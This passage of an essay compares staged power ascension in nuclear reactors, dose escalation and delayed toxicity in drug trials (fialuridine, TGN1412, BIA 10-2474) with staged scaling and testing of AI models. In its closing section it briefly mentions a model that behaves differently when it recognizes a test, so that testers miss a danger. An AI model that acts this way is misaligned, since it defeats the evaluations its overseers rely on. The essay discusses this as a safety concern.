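Four waits of two days would take little more than a week, but the NRC notes that earlier schedules typically allowed at least three months for startup testing, and it asks companies to justify much shorter ones. Most of that time goes to running tests, analysing the results and making repairs. The guide also discourages unnecessary delay, because fission products accumulate as the reactor runs, making the plant more radioactive and faults harder to repair.

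### Olkiluoto 3

Olkiluoto 3, on the west coast of Finland, is a 1,600-megawatt pressurized water reactor of the French EPR design. Its owner, Teollisuuden Voima (TVO), brought it to first criticality on 21 December 2021 (TVO, *The Olkiluoto 3 EPR plant unit started up*, 2021). The company needed further permission from the Finnish regulator to pass 5, 30 and 60 percent power, according to NucNet (2021).

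The crew had raised power to about 27 percent when they connected the plant to the grid on 12 March 2022. World Nuclear News' *Finnish EPR starts supplying electricity* reported that test production would last about four months, but it lasted thirteen.

In May, staff found that material had come off the steam guide plates and entered the turbine's steam reheater, and TVO had to inspect and repair the equipment. The plant first ran at full capacity in late September. On 18 October, TVO announced damage inside the feedwater pumps, which return water to the steam generators. Ten days later it said all four pumps had cracks a few centimetres long (World Nuclear News, *Finnish EPR set to resume test operation*, 2022). Tests were due to resume on 27 December, and regular production began on 16 April 2023, after about 3,300 tests and more than 9,000 test reports (World Nuclear News, *Finnish EPR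 enters regular electricity production*, 2023).

TVO said the cracks had no effect on nuclear safety, but they suggest that passing the tests at a plateau does not guarantee that the equipment is sound. The pumps were of a common type, built larger than usual for this plant, and laboratories could not at first explain why their impellers had cracked (World Nuclear News' *Cracks found in all four OL3 feedwater pumps*). An impeller can deliver its full flow while a crack is growing in it, so a test of its output may well miss the damage. Staff found the cracks during maintenance and inspection.

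### Steam dryers at Quad Cities

Similar damage has also appeared at a plant that had run successfully for decades. Quad Cities, in Illinois, has two boiling water reactors, in which steam forms inside the reactor vessel and passes through a steam dryer, a large metal structure that removes water droplets. In 2002 the plant's owner, Exelon, raised Unit 2's power to almost 18 percent above its original limit. About three months later, instruments began to show odd fluctuations and wetter steam. Exelon shut the reactor down in July and found that a cover plate had broken off the dryer. The repaired dryer failed again in 2003, and later that year the dryer in Unit 1, which had received the same power increase, also lost a piece. Exelon installed stronger dryers in 2005.

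The dryer has no safety function, but loose metal can travel down a steam line and keep a valve from closing. Engineers traced the vibration to steam flowing past the mouths of short pipes that lead to closed relief valves, which made a tone like the one made by blowing across a bottle. The force of a flow normally rises with the square of its speed, so 18 percent more steam should have meant about 39 percent more force. A tone that starts at a particular speed adds far more than that, and engineers cannot detect it in measurements taken at lower speeds.

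Metal fatigue also takes time to develop. At 150 vibrations a second, roughly the rate at Quad Cities, a dryer flexes about 13 million times a day and more than a billion times in three months. The dryer would probably still have been intact after a plateau of a day or two.

The NRC responded by requiring companies to measure the vibration before it broke the metal. When it allowed Vermont Yankee, another boiling water reactor, to raise its power by 20 percent in 2006, the licence required hourly readings from strain gauges on the steam lines during the ascent. The owner had to hold for 24 hours at 105, 110 and 115 percent of the old limit and send its evaluation to the NRC. It could not raise power further until 96 hours after the agency had confirmed receipt. If the readings exceeded a limit curve, it had to reduce power. Regulatory Guide 1.68 now contains a similar rule for boiling water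 reactors. If the data suggest that a dryer might reach its structural limits, the crew lowers the power and re-evaluates the loads before continuing.

A 24-hour hold is enough for this purpose because engineers know how many times steel can flex by a given amount before it fails, so they can use a day of vibration measurements to forecast how the dryer will hold up over years of operation. Without that knowledge, they would have to run the dryer for months and then look inside to learn whether it would last.

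### The American test reactors of 2026

The US Department of Energy wanted at least three advanced test reactors to reach criticality by 4 July 2026, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Four did so between 4 June and 4 July, according to Live in the Future's *150 Days From Kickoff to Nuclear Chain Reaction* (2026), an apparently AI-written article that relays reporting by Reuters and *Power* magazine. Antares Nuclear was first, followed by Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and Aalo Atomics. Deployable reached criticality about 150 days after starting its project.

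The companies treated criticality as a separate stage, with power to come later. Valar is the only one the article describes as having begun to raise power, while Antares and Aalo were aiming to produce electricity in 2027. The article quotes Kathryn Huff, a former head of nuclear energy at the Department of Energy, as saying that a company can pass a zero-power test without real engineering progress on its fuel or design.

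Such reactors have no standard pattern of plateaus, because Regulatory Guide 1.68 covers water-cooled plants and these four use helium or sodium. Bays and colleagues describe a working group of about 30 reactor physicists that is drafting a standard for advanced designs. Under the group's scheme, companies must measure anything needed to demonstrate safety, should measure what shows how large the margins are, and may measure quantities useful only for checking computer codes.

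The NRC can also impose extra conditions during testing when a company uses a prototype to prove a new safety feature. Later plants of the same design may be able to skip the tests that the prototype passed. A zero-power test cannot replace the rest of the programme, because some faults appear only when there is heat to remove. The support plate in the Japanese reactor overheated in this way after the reactor had already reached criticality.

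## Late side effects and the length of the observation period in trials

Reactor engineers can calculate how long to hold at a plateau because they know how fast xenon builds up and how often steel can flex before it cracks. Doctors testing a new drug lack such figures when they choose an observation window, because nobody has taken the drug for long. In cancer trials they usually count dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) only during the first treatment cycle, which generally lasts about four weeks, although many severe side effects appear later.

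### Why trials count only the first cycle

The custom comes from chemotherapy. Its DLTs generally appear early, so a first cycle of 28 days was long enough to catch most of them, according to *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents*. Doctors also give chemotherapy for a limited time. A short window lets the next cohort start sooner, which matters to both patients with advanced cancer and the company paying for the trial.

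Patients take many newer drugs for much longer, until the cancer becomes resistant or the side effects become unbearable, as the French cancer doctor Sophie Postel-Vinay explained in *Redefining Dose-Limiting Toxicity* (2015). For *Phase I trials of molecularly targeted agents* (2011), she and her colleagues had studied the records of 445 patients in 36 trials at two hospitals. They found that 57 percent of the severe side effects came after the first cycle, and that half of the patients had their worst side effect after it.

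Severe side effects were less frequent per cycle in later cycles than in the first. The patients had 24 in 445 first cycles, about five per hundred, and 33 in 1,121 later cycles, about three per hundred. The later total was larger only because there were more later cycles.

Postel-Vinay, Collette and colleagues found a similar result in a larger study, *Towards new methods for the determination of dose limiting toxicities* (2014). They pooled 54 trials with 2,084 patients and found 936 severe side effects in the first cycle and 1,087 in the next five. In 18.6 percent of patients, the first severe side effect came after the first cycle. Not all of these side effects would have counted as DLTs, since protocols usually exclude some severe effects, such as a low white-cell count without fever.

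Chemotherapy may not fit the custom as well as doctors assumed, either. Welsh, Spicer and Sarker (2018), in *Delayed adverse events in phase I trials*, reviewed 127 patients at one British centre. Among those who had a severe side effect, 60 percent of patients on targeted drugs and 58 percent of those on chemotherapy combinations had their first one after the first cycle. Side effects from drugs that stimulate the immune system can take longer still to appear. In 576 melanoma patients on nivolumab, the median time to onset ranged from 5 weeks for skin side effects to 15 weeks for kidney side effects.

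### What a four-week window hides

Suppose 30 percent of patients at some dose will have a DLT within 84 days, and it is equally likely to occur on any of those days. Investigators who observe patients for only 28 days will see a third of the DLTs, a rate of 10 percent. The chance that the 3+3 rule leads to a higher dose is then 91 percent, compared with 49 percent if they observe patients for all 84 days. If 60 percent of patients will have a DLT, investigators see a rate of 20 percent after 28 days, and the shorter observation period raises the chance of escalating from 8 percent to 71 percent.

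The missing DLTs appear when the next cohort is already taking a higher dose, and a 3+3 trial normally has no step for going back to count them. Postel-Vinay's group recommended that investigators consider late DLTs when choosing the next dose. The group did not recommend a longer window, because it would raise costs and delay patients' access to effective drugs. Postel-Vinay cites a survey of 65 trial investigators in which four out of five wanted a longer window, provided that it did not slow recruitment.

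### The cost of waiting

A longer observation window slows recruitment if investigators wait for every result. Testing five doses, with one cohort each, takes at least 20 weeks with a 28-day window and 60 weeks with an 84-day window, even if patients are always available. Yin, Mander and colleagues (2024) point out in *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* that if the window is 28 days, one patient arrives each week and investigators don't wait for results, three earlier patients are still under observation when the fifth arrives. With an 84-day window, eleven are still under observation when the thirteenth arrives.

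The rolling-six design saves some of this time. In a 3+3 trial, the fourth patient has to wait until the first three have finished their window. In a rolling-six trial, the fourth, fifth and sixth patients take the current dose straight away if any of those results are still missing. The dose goes up once at least three patients have been treated at the current level and all have finished without a DLT, or once no more than one of six patients can have one. If two patients have DLTs, the dose is too toxic.

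The design reduces the number of patients turned away, but more patients take a dose before anyone knows its effects, and recruitment still stops when six are waiting for results. It therefore suits short observation periods. Yin and colleagues found 76 published trials that used it, and only five had an observation period longer than one treatment cycle.

### Counting patients in proportion to their follow-up

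The statisticians Cheung and Chappell proposed a way to use unfinished results in *Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities* (2000). Their time-to-event continual reassessment method (TITE-CRM) extends the CRM to patients who are still inside the observation window. A patient who has had a DLT counts fully. A patient whom the investigators have followed for time u, out of a window of length T, without a DLT counts with weight

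w = u/T

The weight follows from an assumption about timing. If a DLT is equally likely to come at any moment in the window, a fraction u/T of all the DLTs will have appeared by time u. A patient whose chance of a DLT over the whole window is p therefore has a chance of p × u/T of having had one by then. In the CRM's power model, where p = s^a and s is the initial guess for the dose, the likelihood of the results so far is then

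L(a) = ∏ (wᵢ sᵢ^a)^(yᵢ) × (1 − wᵢ sᵢ^a)^(1 − yᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 if patient i has had a DLT and 0 if not. When all the patients have finished the window, every weight is 1 and the formula becomes that of the ordinary CRM.

The earlier CRM example, with the same guesses and target of 0.30, shows the effect. Suppose now that five patients have taken dose 3 and one has had a DLT. The other four have had none, and all are at the same point in an 84-day window.

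| Follow-up of the four patients without a DLT | Weight of each | Estimate at dose 2 | Estimate at dose 3 | Estimate at dose 4 | Next patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 1/3 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.42 | Dose 3 again |
| 56 days | 2/3 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.38 | Dose 3 again |
| 84 days | 1 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.32 | Dose 4 |

Investigators using a 28-day window would give these four patients full weight after four weeks and move to dose 4 eight weeks sooner. With the TITE-CRM, investigators can keep recruiting at dose 3 while the evidence builds up.

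The method has performed better than both 3+3 and rolling six in simulations. Van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues (2020) report in *Practicalities in running early-phase trials* that it identified the MTD more accurately than rolling six without exposing more patients to toxic doses. It also shortens trials. Yin and colleagues replayed a pancreatic cancer trial that had lasted 75 weeks and calculated that, with the same number of patients, it would have taken 162 weeks if each decision had waited for full follow-up.

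The replay also showed that the investigators had broken a rule requiring two patients to complete nine weeks at a dose before anyone took a higher one. The fifth patient received a higher dose when only one patient had done so. The investigators may have added together the partial follow-up of several patients, but they gave no explanation. Such checks were seldom possible, because only five of 61 TITE-CRM trials had published enough detail for Yin and colleagues to repeat even the final calculation.

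### When the assumed timing is wrong

The weights mislead investigators if DLTs cluster at one end of the window. Suppose that every DLT occurs in the last 28 days of the 84-day window, and that ten patients have reached day 56 without one. The method gives each of them a weight of two thirds. If the true rate is 30 percent, it calculates the probability of ten such results as 0.8^10, or 11 percent, so it treats them as fairly strong evidence that the rate is lower. But they are no evidence of that, because no patient could have had a DLT by day 56.

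If every DLT occurs in the first 28 days, the weighting errs in the opposite direction. A patient who reaches day 28 without a DLT will not have one later, but still counts as only a third of a full observation, so the trial stays at low doses longer than necessary. Both errors disappear once every patient has completed the observation window, but by then later patients may have received too high a dose.

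Investigators can change the weights if they know something about when side effects tend to occur. In a trial that combined olaparib with chemotherapy and radiation for lung cancer, van Werkhoven and colleagues in the Netherlands used a one-year window and expected about as many DLTs in the first three months as in the other nine. They therefore gave a patient who had completed three months a weight of one half instead of one quarter. At least three patients also had to spend three months on a dose before anyone received the next one.

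The investigators can also check whether waiting could change the next dose. They work out that dose twice, assuming first that every patient still in the observation window will have a dose-limiting toxicity, and then that none will. If the result is the same, they have no reason to pause recruitment.

None of this helps much if the timing of side effects is unknown, and many trials don't report it. Of the 61 TITE-CRM trials, 33 assumed that DLTs were equally likely throughout the window, and 35 did not report when their DLTs occurred. A harm that first appears after the window closes gets no weight, and the same would be true of a harm that appears after a fixed waiting period for a new AI model.

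### The fialuridine trial of 1993

Fialuridine was a drug for chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. According to BioWorld, 67 people had taken part in trials of it before 1993, none for more than four weeks. In the last of these trials, doctors at the US National Institutes of Health gave it to 24 patients for 28 days. They tested four doses on six patients each, and assessed each dose before starting the next. The side effects were mild. Virus levels fell but usually rose again, so the doctors planned a six-month course.

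The new trial of fialuridine (FIAU) began in March 1993 and eventually had 15 patients. It tested two daily dose levels, four to ten times lower than those in early trials, but treatment was to last 24 weeks instead of four. Ten patients started within a month of each other, without the usual delay to watch for harm, because most had recently taken part in the 28-day trial and the doctors knew them well. These details come from the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), which an expert committee wrote for the US government.

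For eight weeks the patients had only mild side effects, and the amount of virus in their blood fell steeply. After the ninth week, nausea, vomiting and abdominal cramps grew worse. On 22 June the doctors reviewed the trial and decided to continue for another week, because six of the first ten patients no longer had detectable virus. On 25 June, in the 13th week, a 42-year-old man who had stopped taking the drug 17 days earlier was found to have liver failure. The doctors ended the trial the next day.

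Seven of the ten patients who had taken the drug for more than two months developed severe liver damage. Five died between 5 July and 31 August, and the other two survived after liver transplants. One of the five who died had no new complaints, and his liver was working well, when doctors examined him on 26 June and told him to stop the drug. He died 20 days later. Three patients had already stopped because of side effects, on 8, 10 and 15 June, and all three died.

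The drug's mechanism probably explains why stopping it did not help. Fialuridine interferes with the virus because it resembles one of the building blocks of DNA, but human cells also build it into the DNA of their mitochondria, which supply them with energy. In *Hepatic failure and lactic acidosis due to fialuridine (fiau)*, McKenzie, Fried and colleagues (1995) reported abnormal mitochondria and heavy deposits of fat in the patients' liver cells. Faulty mitochondrial DNA would remain after the drug had left the blood, so a patient could feel well while the liver was already failing.

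The drug also stayed in the body longer than anyone had thought. Early measurements gave a half-life of one to four hours, but a more sensitive test, not available until mid-June 1993, gave 28 to 30 hours. By the formula for repeated doses, the peak level of a drug taken every eight hours levels off at about 1.3 times the first peak if the half-life is four hours, and at nearly six times if it is 30 hours. The Institute of Medicine's committee thought that knowing the longer half-life might have made the doctors more cautious, but that they were unlikely to have stopped an apparently successful treatment because of it.

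Doctors normally detect liver damage by a rise in certain enzymes in the blood, but in hepatitis B the same rise can mean that the body is clearing the virus. After long discussion, the trial's doctors, the sponsor and the FDA therefore left enzyme levels out of the rules for reducing the dose. A strict enzyme rule might not have worked anyway, since the enzymes rose only modestly in most of the patients who died.

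The 28-day trial included six months of follow-up, during which one patient died, four months after his last dose. He had the same pattern of organ damage that later killed the others, but he had recently had gallbladder surgery, and the doctors could not tell whether the drug was the cause. Two patients, including him, developed nerve damage months after treatment. The longer follow-up gave the doctors more to observe, but an illness that appears long after treatment has more possible causes.

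Reviewers disagreed about how to handle such cases. An FDA task force wanted investigators to assume that the drug had caused every ambiguous illness. The Institute of Medicine's committee objected that this would ignore other evidence and lead companies to abandon good drugs. It recommended at least six months of follow-up for any drug suspected of altering DNA, but doubted that its recommendations would have prevented the deaths. I don't see an easy way to choose between these positions, but one death among 24 patients is about 4 percent, and a rule based only on numbers would not have stopped a trial at that rate.

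### The FDA's turn away from the maximum tolerated dose

Fialuridine was an extreme case. More often, the problem with long treatment is a side effect that patients can bear for a month but not for a year. Mark Ratain of the University of Chicago told Precision Oncology News that the FDA had long excused cancer drug developers from finding the best dose, because patients needed the drugs quickly and people wrongly believed that higher doses were better. The agency set out to change this with Project Optimus, and in August 2024 it published final recommendations, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products*.

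The FDA argues that investigators find the MTD by watching a few patients for a short time, although patients may then take a targeted drug for months or years. A dose chosen this way may be needlessly high, and patients who can't tolerate it may stop taking a drug that was helping them. Postel-Vinay gives the example of the lung cancer drug ceritinib. The FDA approved 750 milligrams a day, but its reviewers worried about the effects on the stomach and gut and asked for studies of lower doses taken with food.

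Companies should therefore compare several dose levels by how well patients keep up the treatment. The FDA asks how long patients stayed on each level, what share received every planned dose, and how many had to interrupt, reduce or stop treatment. It also asks when patients first had their dose changed and how long interruptions lasted. Persistent mild side effects count too, such as diarrhoea that never becomes severe, and the agency suggests asking patients directly about their symptoms.

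These measures detect harm that the usual definition of a DLT misses. In the pooled study of 54 trials, 15 percent of patients received less than three quarters of their intended dose in the first cycle, but only 9 percent of those patients had a DLT as their protocol defined it. Postel-Vinay's group had proposed a similar approach, in which investigators would keep using first-cycle results to decide when to escalate, then use results from every cycle to choose the dose for later trials.

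The FDA's recommendations are not binding, and they set no minimum length for the window used during escalation. Adoption has also been slow. Over 80 percent of the articles covered by *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* still treat toxicity as a yes-or-no outcome.

The FDA also tells companies to write down in advance what they will do, such as pausing the trial or closing one of its arms, if too many patients need a lower dose or have serious side effects. Under such a rule, the fialuridine trial might have stopped about ten days sooner, in mid-June 1993, when the doctors had cut the dose for four of the first ten patients and three of them had stopped taking the drug. Stopping the trial then would still have been too late for those three patients.

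## BIA 10-2474 and TGN1412, two trials in which the next dose was not safe

The fialuridine patients became seriously ill only after two months of treatment. Two later trials harmed healthy volunteers much faster. In London in 2006, the first dose of an antibody called TGN1412 put all six people who received it in critical care within a day. In Rennes, France, in 2016, a drug called BIA 10-2474 killed one volunteer and injured four others, after 84 people had taken smaller total amounts without serious harm. European regulators tightened their rules for first trials after each accident.

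### TGN1412 in London

T cells, which direct much of the immune response, normally need two signals before they act. TGN1412 attached to the receptor for one of these signals and could activate T cells without the other, according to *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm*. TeGenero, which developed TGN1412, hoped to use it to treat a form of leukaemia.

The trial was to have four cohorts of eight people, with six in each receiving the drug and two a placebo. *Design of dose-escalation trials* (Bailey, 2008) gives the planned doses as 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which are steps of fivefold, fourfold and two-and-a-half-fold, but the trial never got past the lowest dose.

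On 13 March 2006, staff infused the first volunteer with the drug at 8:00 and the others at ten-minute intervals, so all six had received it by 9:00. The activated T cells released large amounts of cytokines, the signalling proteins that drive inflammation. The reactions began within minutes of the first infusion, according to the review *TGN1412*. Staff moved the first volunteer to critical care at 20:40 and the last at 1:00 the next morning, and all six survived.

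The ten-minute gaps gave the staff almost no time to see how one volunteer reacted before dosing the next. A working party of the Royal Statistical Society, to which Bailey belonged, later recommended a proper interval between volunteers. If harm appears suddenly, staff can stop before they dose anyone else, and if it is delayed, they can at least treat the sick one at a time.

### A starting dose based on the smallest effect

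These volunteers were the first people to take the drug, so their safety depended on the starting dose, and rules for raising the dose could not have protected them. Investigators usually set the starting dose by taking the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose that did no detectable harm to animals, converting it to a human equivalent and dividing by a safety factor. *TGN1412* attributes the failure of this method in London to a subtle difference between the drug's target in monkeys and in people, which may have made the drug far more potent in people. The monkeys had also released low levels of cytokines, which should have made the developers more cautious.

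The alternative is to start from the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people. Investigators estimate it partly from tests on human cells. If a drug works by occupying a receptor, the share of receptors it occupies at concentration C is

C/(C + K)

where K is the concentration that fills half of them. To fill 10 percent of the receptors, the concentration must be K/9. To fill 90 percent, it must be 9K, which is 81 times higher. A dose near the upper figure might look harmless in an animal whose cells barely respond to the drug, yet have nearly its full effect in a person.

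In 2007, a year after the accident, the European Medicines Agency published a guideline on first-in-human trials. Companies were expected to use the MABEL for drugs that met its criteria for high risk, and could use the NOAEL for others. BIA 10-2474 did not meet the criteria.

### BIA 10-2474 in Rennes

The Portuguese company Bial designed BIA 10-2474 to block fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH), an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. Bial hoped that higher anandamide levels would relieve nerve pain. Other companies had developed about ten similar drugs. None had reached the market, often because the benefit was disappointing, but they had not caused brain damage.

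The fullest account of the trial is the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), by independent experts whom the French medicines regulator, ANSM, asked to investigate. Biotrial, the contract research company that ran the trial, gave the first cohort 0.25 milligrams, about one four-hundredth of the human equivalent of the NOAEL, and continued as follows.

| Part of the trial | Doses | People who took the drug | Most that one person took in total | Serious harm |
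|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single doses | 0.25 to 100 mg | 48 | 100 mg | None |
| Ten daily doses | 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mg | 24 | 200 mg | None |
| Ten daily doses planned, five or six given | 50 mg | 6 | 300 mg | Five injured, one of whom died |

Another 12 people took 40 milligrams in a test of how food affected the drug. The last cohort was to take 100 milligrams a day.

The 50-milligram cohort began on 6 January 2016. On the evening of 10 January, after the fifth dose, one volunteer became ill and went to Rennes University Hospital. The neurologist Gilles Edan told Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, that doctors there at first suspected a stroke. At 8:00 the next morning, Biotrial's staff gave the other five volunteers their sixth and final dose without waiting for the results of the first volunteer's brain scan.

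The first volunteer was brain dead three days after the symptoms began. Two others grew worse for three or four days, then improved, but still had problems with coordination and memory when they left hospital. Two more had mild symptoms and recovered without apparent lasting damage, and the sixth had no symptoms.

*Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (Kerbrat, Ferré and colleagues), published that November, describes the clinical findings in four of the six volunteers. According to HealthDay (2016), these were the four who had agreed to publication. Three of them had a disorder that began on the fifth day or later and worsened quickly. Scans showed symmetrical damage, including tiny bleeds, in the pons, part of the brainstem, and in the hippocampi, which are important for memory.

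### The likely causes

The committee concluded that the drug had clearly caused the injuries. It thought a dosing error very unlikely and ruled out both an infection and a genetic trait common to all the injured volunteers. Its main explanation has three parts.

The volunteers who fell ill were taking 50 milligrams of BIA 10-2474 a day, far more than the drug needed to block its target, the enzyme FAAH. From animal data, Bial could expect 10 to 40 milligrams to block FAAH completely in people. In the trial, 0.25 milligrams blocked about half of the enzyme's activity, and 5 milligrams, a tenth of what those volunteers were taking, blocked nearly all of it.

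Any excess drug could act on other targets, and BIA 10-2474 was not very selective. In laboratory tests, it blocked some other enzymes at concentrations only 50 to 100 times higher than those that blocked FAAH. For a rival drug from Pfizer, the ratio was about 14,000. If 0.25 milligrams of BIA 10-2474 blocks half of the FAAH, and drug levels rise in proportion to dose, an enzyme 50 to 100 times less sensitive would be half blocked at 12.5 to 25 milligrams. With Pfizer's ratio, that dose would be 3,500 milligrams. These estimates are rough, because ratios measured in a test tube may not hold in the brain.

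The drug also built up more than expected. When the body's means of clearing a drug are nearly saturated, a modest increase in dose can cause a large increase in its level. If the body can clear at most V milligrams a day and someone takes R milligrams a day, the level settles at

K × R/(V − R)

where K is the level at which clearance runs at half its maximum. Suppose that V is 60 milligrams a day, an invented figure that exaggerates what happened in Rennes.

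| Daily dose | Level at which the drug settles | Level expected by scaling up from 5 mg |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 0.09 K | 0.09 K |
| 10 mg | 0.20 K | 0.18 K |
| 20 mg | 0.50 K | 0.36 K |
| 50 mg | 5.0 K | 0.91 K |
| 100 mg | Never settles | 1.8 K |

The drug level rises without limit as R approaches V, much as the number of neutrons in a reactor does as k approaches 1. This effect is almost absent in the 10-milligram cohort but clear in the 20-milligram cohort. In Rennes, exposure to the drug began to rise faster than the dose at about 20 milligrams a day. Because blood analysis took time, the latest drug levels the investigators had when they moved to 50 milligrams were from the 10-milligram cohort.

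The half-life measured after single doses was also misleading. It averaged about 10 hours at 100 milligrams, and if that had held for daily doses, the drug's level would have been within 1 percent of its final value after three days. But in the 50-milligram cohort, levels were still rising slowly at the fifth and sixth doses, so some volunteers must have been clearing the drug more slowly.

Van Esbroeck, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Activity-based protein profiling reveals off-target proteins of the FAAH inhibitor BIA 10-2474*, later tested whether the drug had acted on other enzymes. They found that it blocked several enzymes that break down fats and that Pfizer's drug did not block. But they used human cells and brain samples from people who had not been in the trial, and did not show that blocking these enzymes caused the injuries. They described the cause as still unknown.

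ANSM's committee could not choose between this mechanism and another, in which a fragment of the molecule breaks off and binds to proteins in the brain. It also couldn't explain why four animal species had tolerated much larger doses without similar injuries. The total dose doesn't fully explain the outcomes either, since the volunteer who died had taken 250 milligrams and the five who survived had each taken 300.

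### Why the earlier cohorts gave no warning

Before January 2016, 84 people had taken the drug without serious harm. If they had faced the same risk as the 50-milligram cohort, the upper bound on that risk would have been about 3.5 percent, by the same calculation that gives 39 percent for six people. But five of the next six were injured. The earlier results were weak evidence about the new dose because none of the 84 had taken more than 200 milligrams in total, as Le Quotidien du Médecin noted.

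Every rule described earlier for choosing the next dose would have allowed the trial to continue, because they all use counts of harmed patients and the count was zero. They also assume that a higher dose is no safer than a lower one. In Rennes, a single dose of 100 milligrams was harmless but five daily doses of 50 milligrams caused harm, so the assumption holds there only if "dose" means the body's exposure to the drug over time.

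Other measurements provided the useful warnings. The investigators knew the enzyme was almost fully blocked at 5 milligrams, a sign that further increases would bring little benefit. Above that dose, the enzyme reading, like a saturated neutron counter, could not distinguish 5 milligrams from 50. Yet they kept their plan to go to 100 milligrams. ANSM's committee thought revising it would have been logical, because developers of similar drugs had used such measurements to adjust their doses.

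They might also have missed mild symptoms. Although the drug acted on the brain, nobody tested the volunteers' memory or thinking. Two people taking 10 milligrams a day had brief episodes of blurred vision, which the investigators and the trial's monitoring committee considered irrelevant. Nobody on higher doses reported this.

Animal results were also ambiguous. ANSM's committee noted brain damage in three rodents at very high doses but thought it too common in such studies to count as a warning. The review *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* is less reassuring, reporting unsteadiness and weakness in animals even at doses below the toxic range. The committee warned against reading the animal data with hindsight, which makes it easy to see these signs as important.

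### What changed in 2017

Biotrial's protocol broadly complied with the rules of the time, which ANSM's committee regarded as part of the problem. The 2007 guideline advised only that investigators raise doses "with caution", taking account of risks found in animal studies. The European Medicines Agency's revised version, *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), took effect in February 2018 and is much more specific.

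| Decision | In Rennes | In the 2017 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest dose | 100 mg, 20 times the dose that blocked nearly all the enzyme | For healthy volunteers, generally within the range where the drug has its intended effect |
| Size of the last step taken | 2.5 times, after steps of 2 | A maximum increase set in advance, with smaller steps if effects rise steeply or the drug builds up disproportionately |
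| Evidence for the step | Drug levels from two cohorts earlier | Data from the cohort just before, though reduced data on drug levels may sometimes be enough |
| Start of a repeated-dose cohort | All eight volunteers at once | Usually one person on the drug and one on placebo first |
| Reaction that stops dosing | Severe intolerance in four of eight people | One serious reaction, or two severe ones in the same cohort |

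The exposure cap is probably the most important change. Companies must now state in advance the highest level of the drug that volunteers may reach, and compare it with the highest level in any individual, not the average. They should take into account the point at which the target is fully blocked and more drug would produce no further benefit. They may go beyond the useful range if they can justify it scientifically, but not to find the maximum tolerated dose, as cancer trials do. Such a cap would probably have stopped the Rennes escalation well short of 50 milligrams.

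Sentinel dosing means giving the drug to one person before the rest. Biotrial had done this for single doses but not for daily ones. In London, it would have spared five of the six volunteers who received TGN1412, because all six reacted severely and quickly. In Rennes, the benefit would have depended on who went first and how long the others waited. If the volunteer who died had started one day ahead, the others would have taken four doses, or 200 milligrams each, by the time of the first symptoms. If the volunteer who never had symptoms had gone first, even a ten-day wait would have revealed nothing. The guideline does not fix the interval, which should reflect how the drug behaves and how uncertain its effects are.

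The stopping rule also depends on judgment, because it covers only reactions that the drug may have caused. The doctors in Rennes first suspected a stroke, which can happen by chance. But healthy volunteers gain nothing from the next dose, so delaying it by a day does little harm. In such a trial, investigators should presume the drug is responsible until they can show otherwise. Nobody knows whether skipping the sixth dose would have reduced the injuries.

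The European Medicines Agency now wants healthy volunteers to start any drug at a dose below the level expected to have an effect, unless the company has a strong reason to start higher. Starting that low would have made a difference in London but probably not in Rennes, where the first dose was already very small and did no harm.

### Smaller steps, ceilings and first exposures in AI

Some of these precautions could also apply to scaling AI in stages, but the examples here are illustrations, and no AI developer is known to have adopted them from drug trials.

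A developer could easily repeat the timing mistake in Rennes. Suppose that each new model uses four times the effective compute of the last, and that thorough safety tests take longer than the gap between training runs. The developer then starts training the fifth model with test results only from the third, so it has to extrapolate over a sixteenfold increase, even though its policy describes every step as fourfold. Waiting for the fourth model's results would limit the extrapolation to fourfold.

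Steps should also be smaller when a developer understands less about what it is changing. A developer that adds compute to a familiar kind of pretraining can at least extrapolate from earlier models. With a new RL method it has much less to extrapolate from, even if the run uses the same amount of compute, and some abilities appear abruptly. The planned steps in Rennes were the opposite of what the committee considered sensible, because the proportional increase was largest near the top of the range, where the drug's behaviour was least certain.

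A ceiling is harder to transfer to AI. Once a drug has fully blocked an enzyme, more of it is useless, but AI companies expect almost any gain in general capability to be valuable to someone. But for a particular job, benefits level off. A company that uses a model to sort invoices may gain nothing from one that can also find flaws in computer networks, or from giving the model access to its payroll. It could choose the least capable model that does the work well and give it the fewest permissions it needs. That would limit the danger from each use but not how capable the most advanced models become.

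Sentinel dosing has a closer counterpart in AI, where a developer could run one copy of a new model with few permissions and examine what it did before running thousands inside the company. Because all the copies share the same flaws, one copy can represent the rest better than one volunteer can represent other people. But one copy is unlikely to reveal rare failures. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of a thousand, a sentinel that completes 100 tasks has less than a 10 percent chance of doing it, while a thousand copies completing 100 tasks each would do it about 100 times.

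Testing one copy also can't reveal harm that arises only when many copies work together, just as testing a single dose of BIA 10-2474 couldn't reveal harm that took several doses to appear. A developer could treat the number of copies as another dose and raise it in steps, from one to ten to a hundred, checking the records at each step before adding more.

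## Delayed and hidden effects in AI systems

The fialuridine patients felt well while the drug was already damaging their livers. An AI model can likewise pass its tests and still be dangerous. Sometimes the danger arises only later, when people give the model new tools or use it in new ways. Testers can also miss a danger that is already present, because their tests are too short or because the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

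### Abilities that appear after release

A patient who has tolerated a drug for months can fall ill after starting a second medicine that slows the body's removal of the first, because the same dose now has a stronger effect. Similarly, an AI model can become more capable without any change to its weights as people find better ways to use it.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an approach in which testers re-evaluate a released model whenever it is likely to have become more capable. That might be when the developer gives the model a new tool such as web search, trains it further for a particular field, or lets customers train it further. Another company may also release software that makes the model better at working alone.

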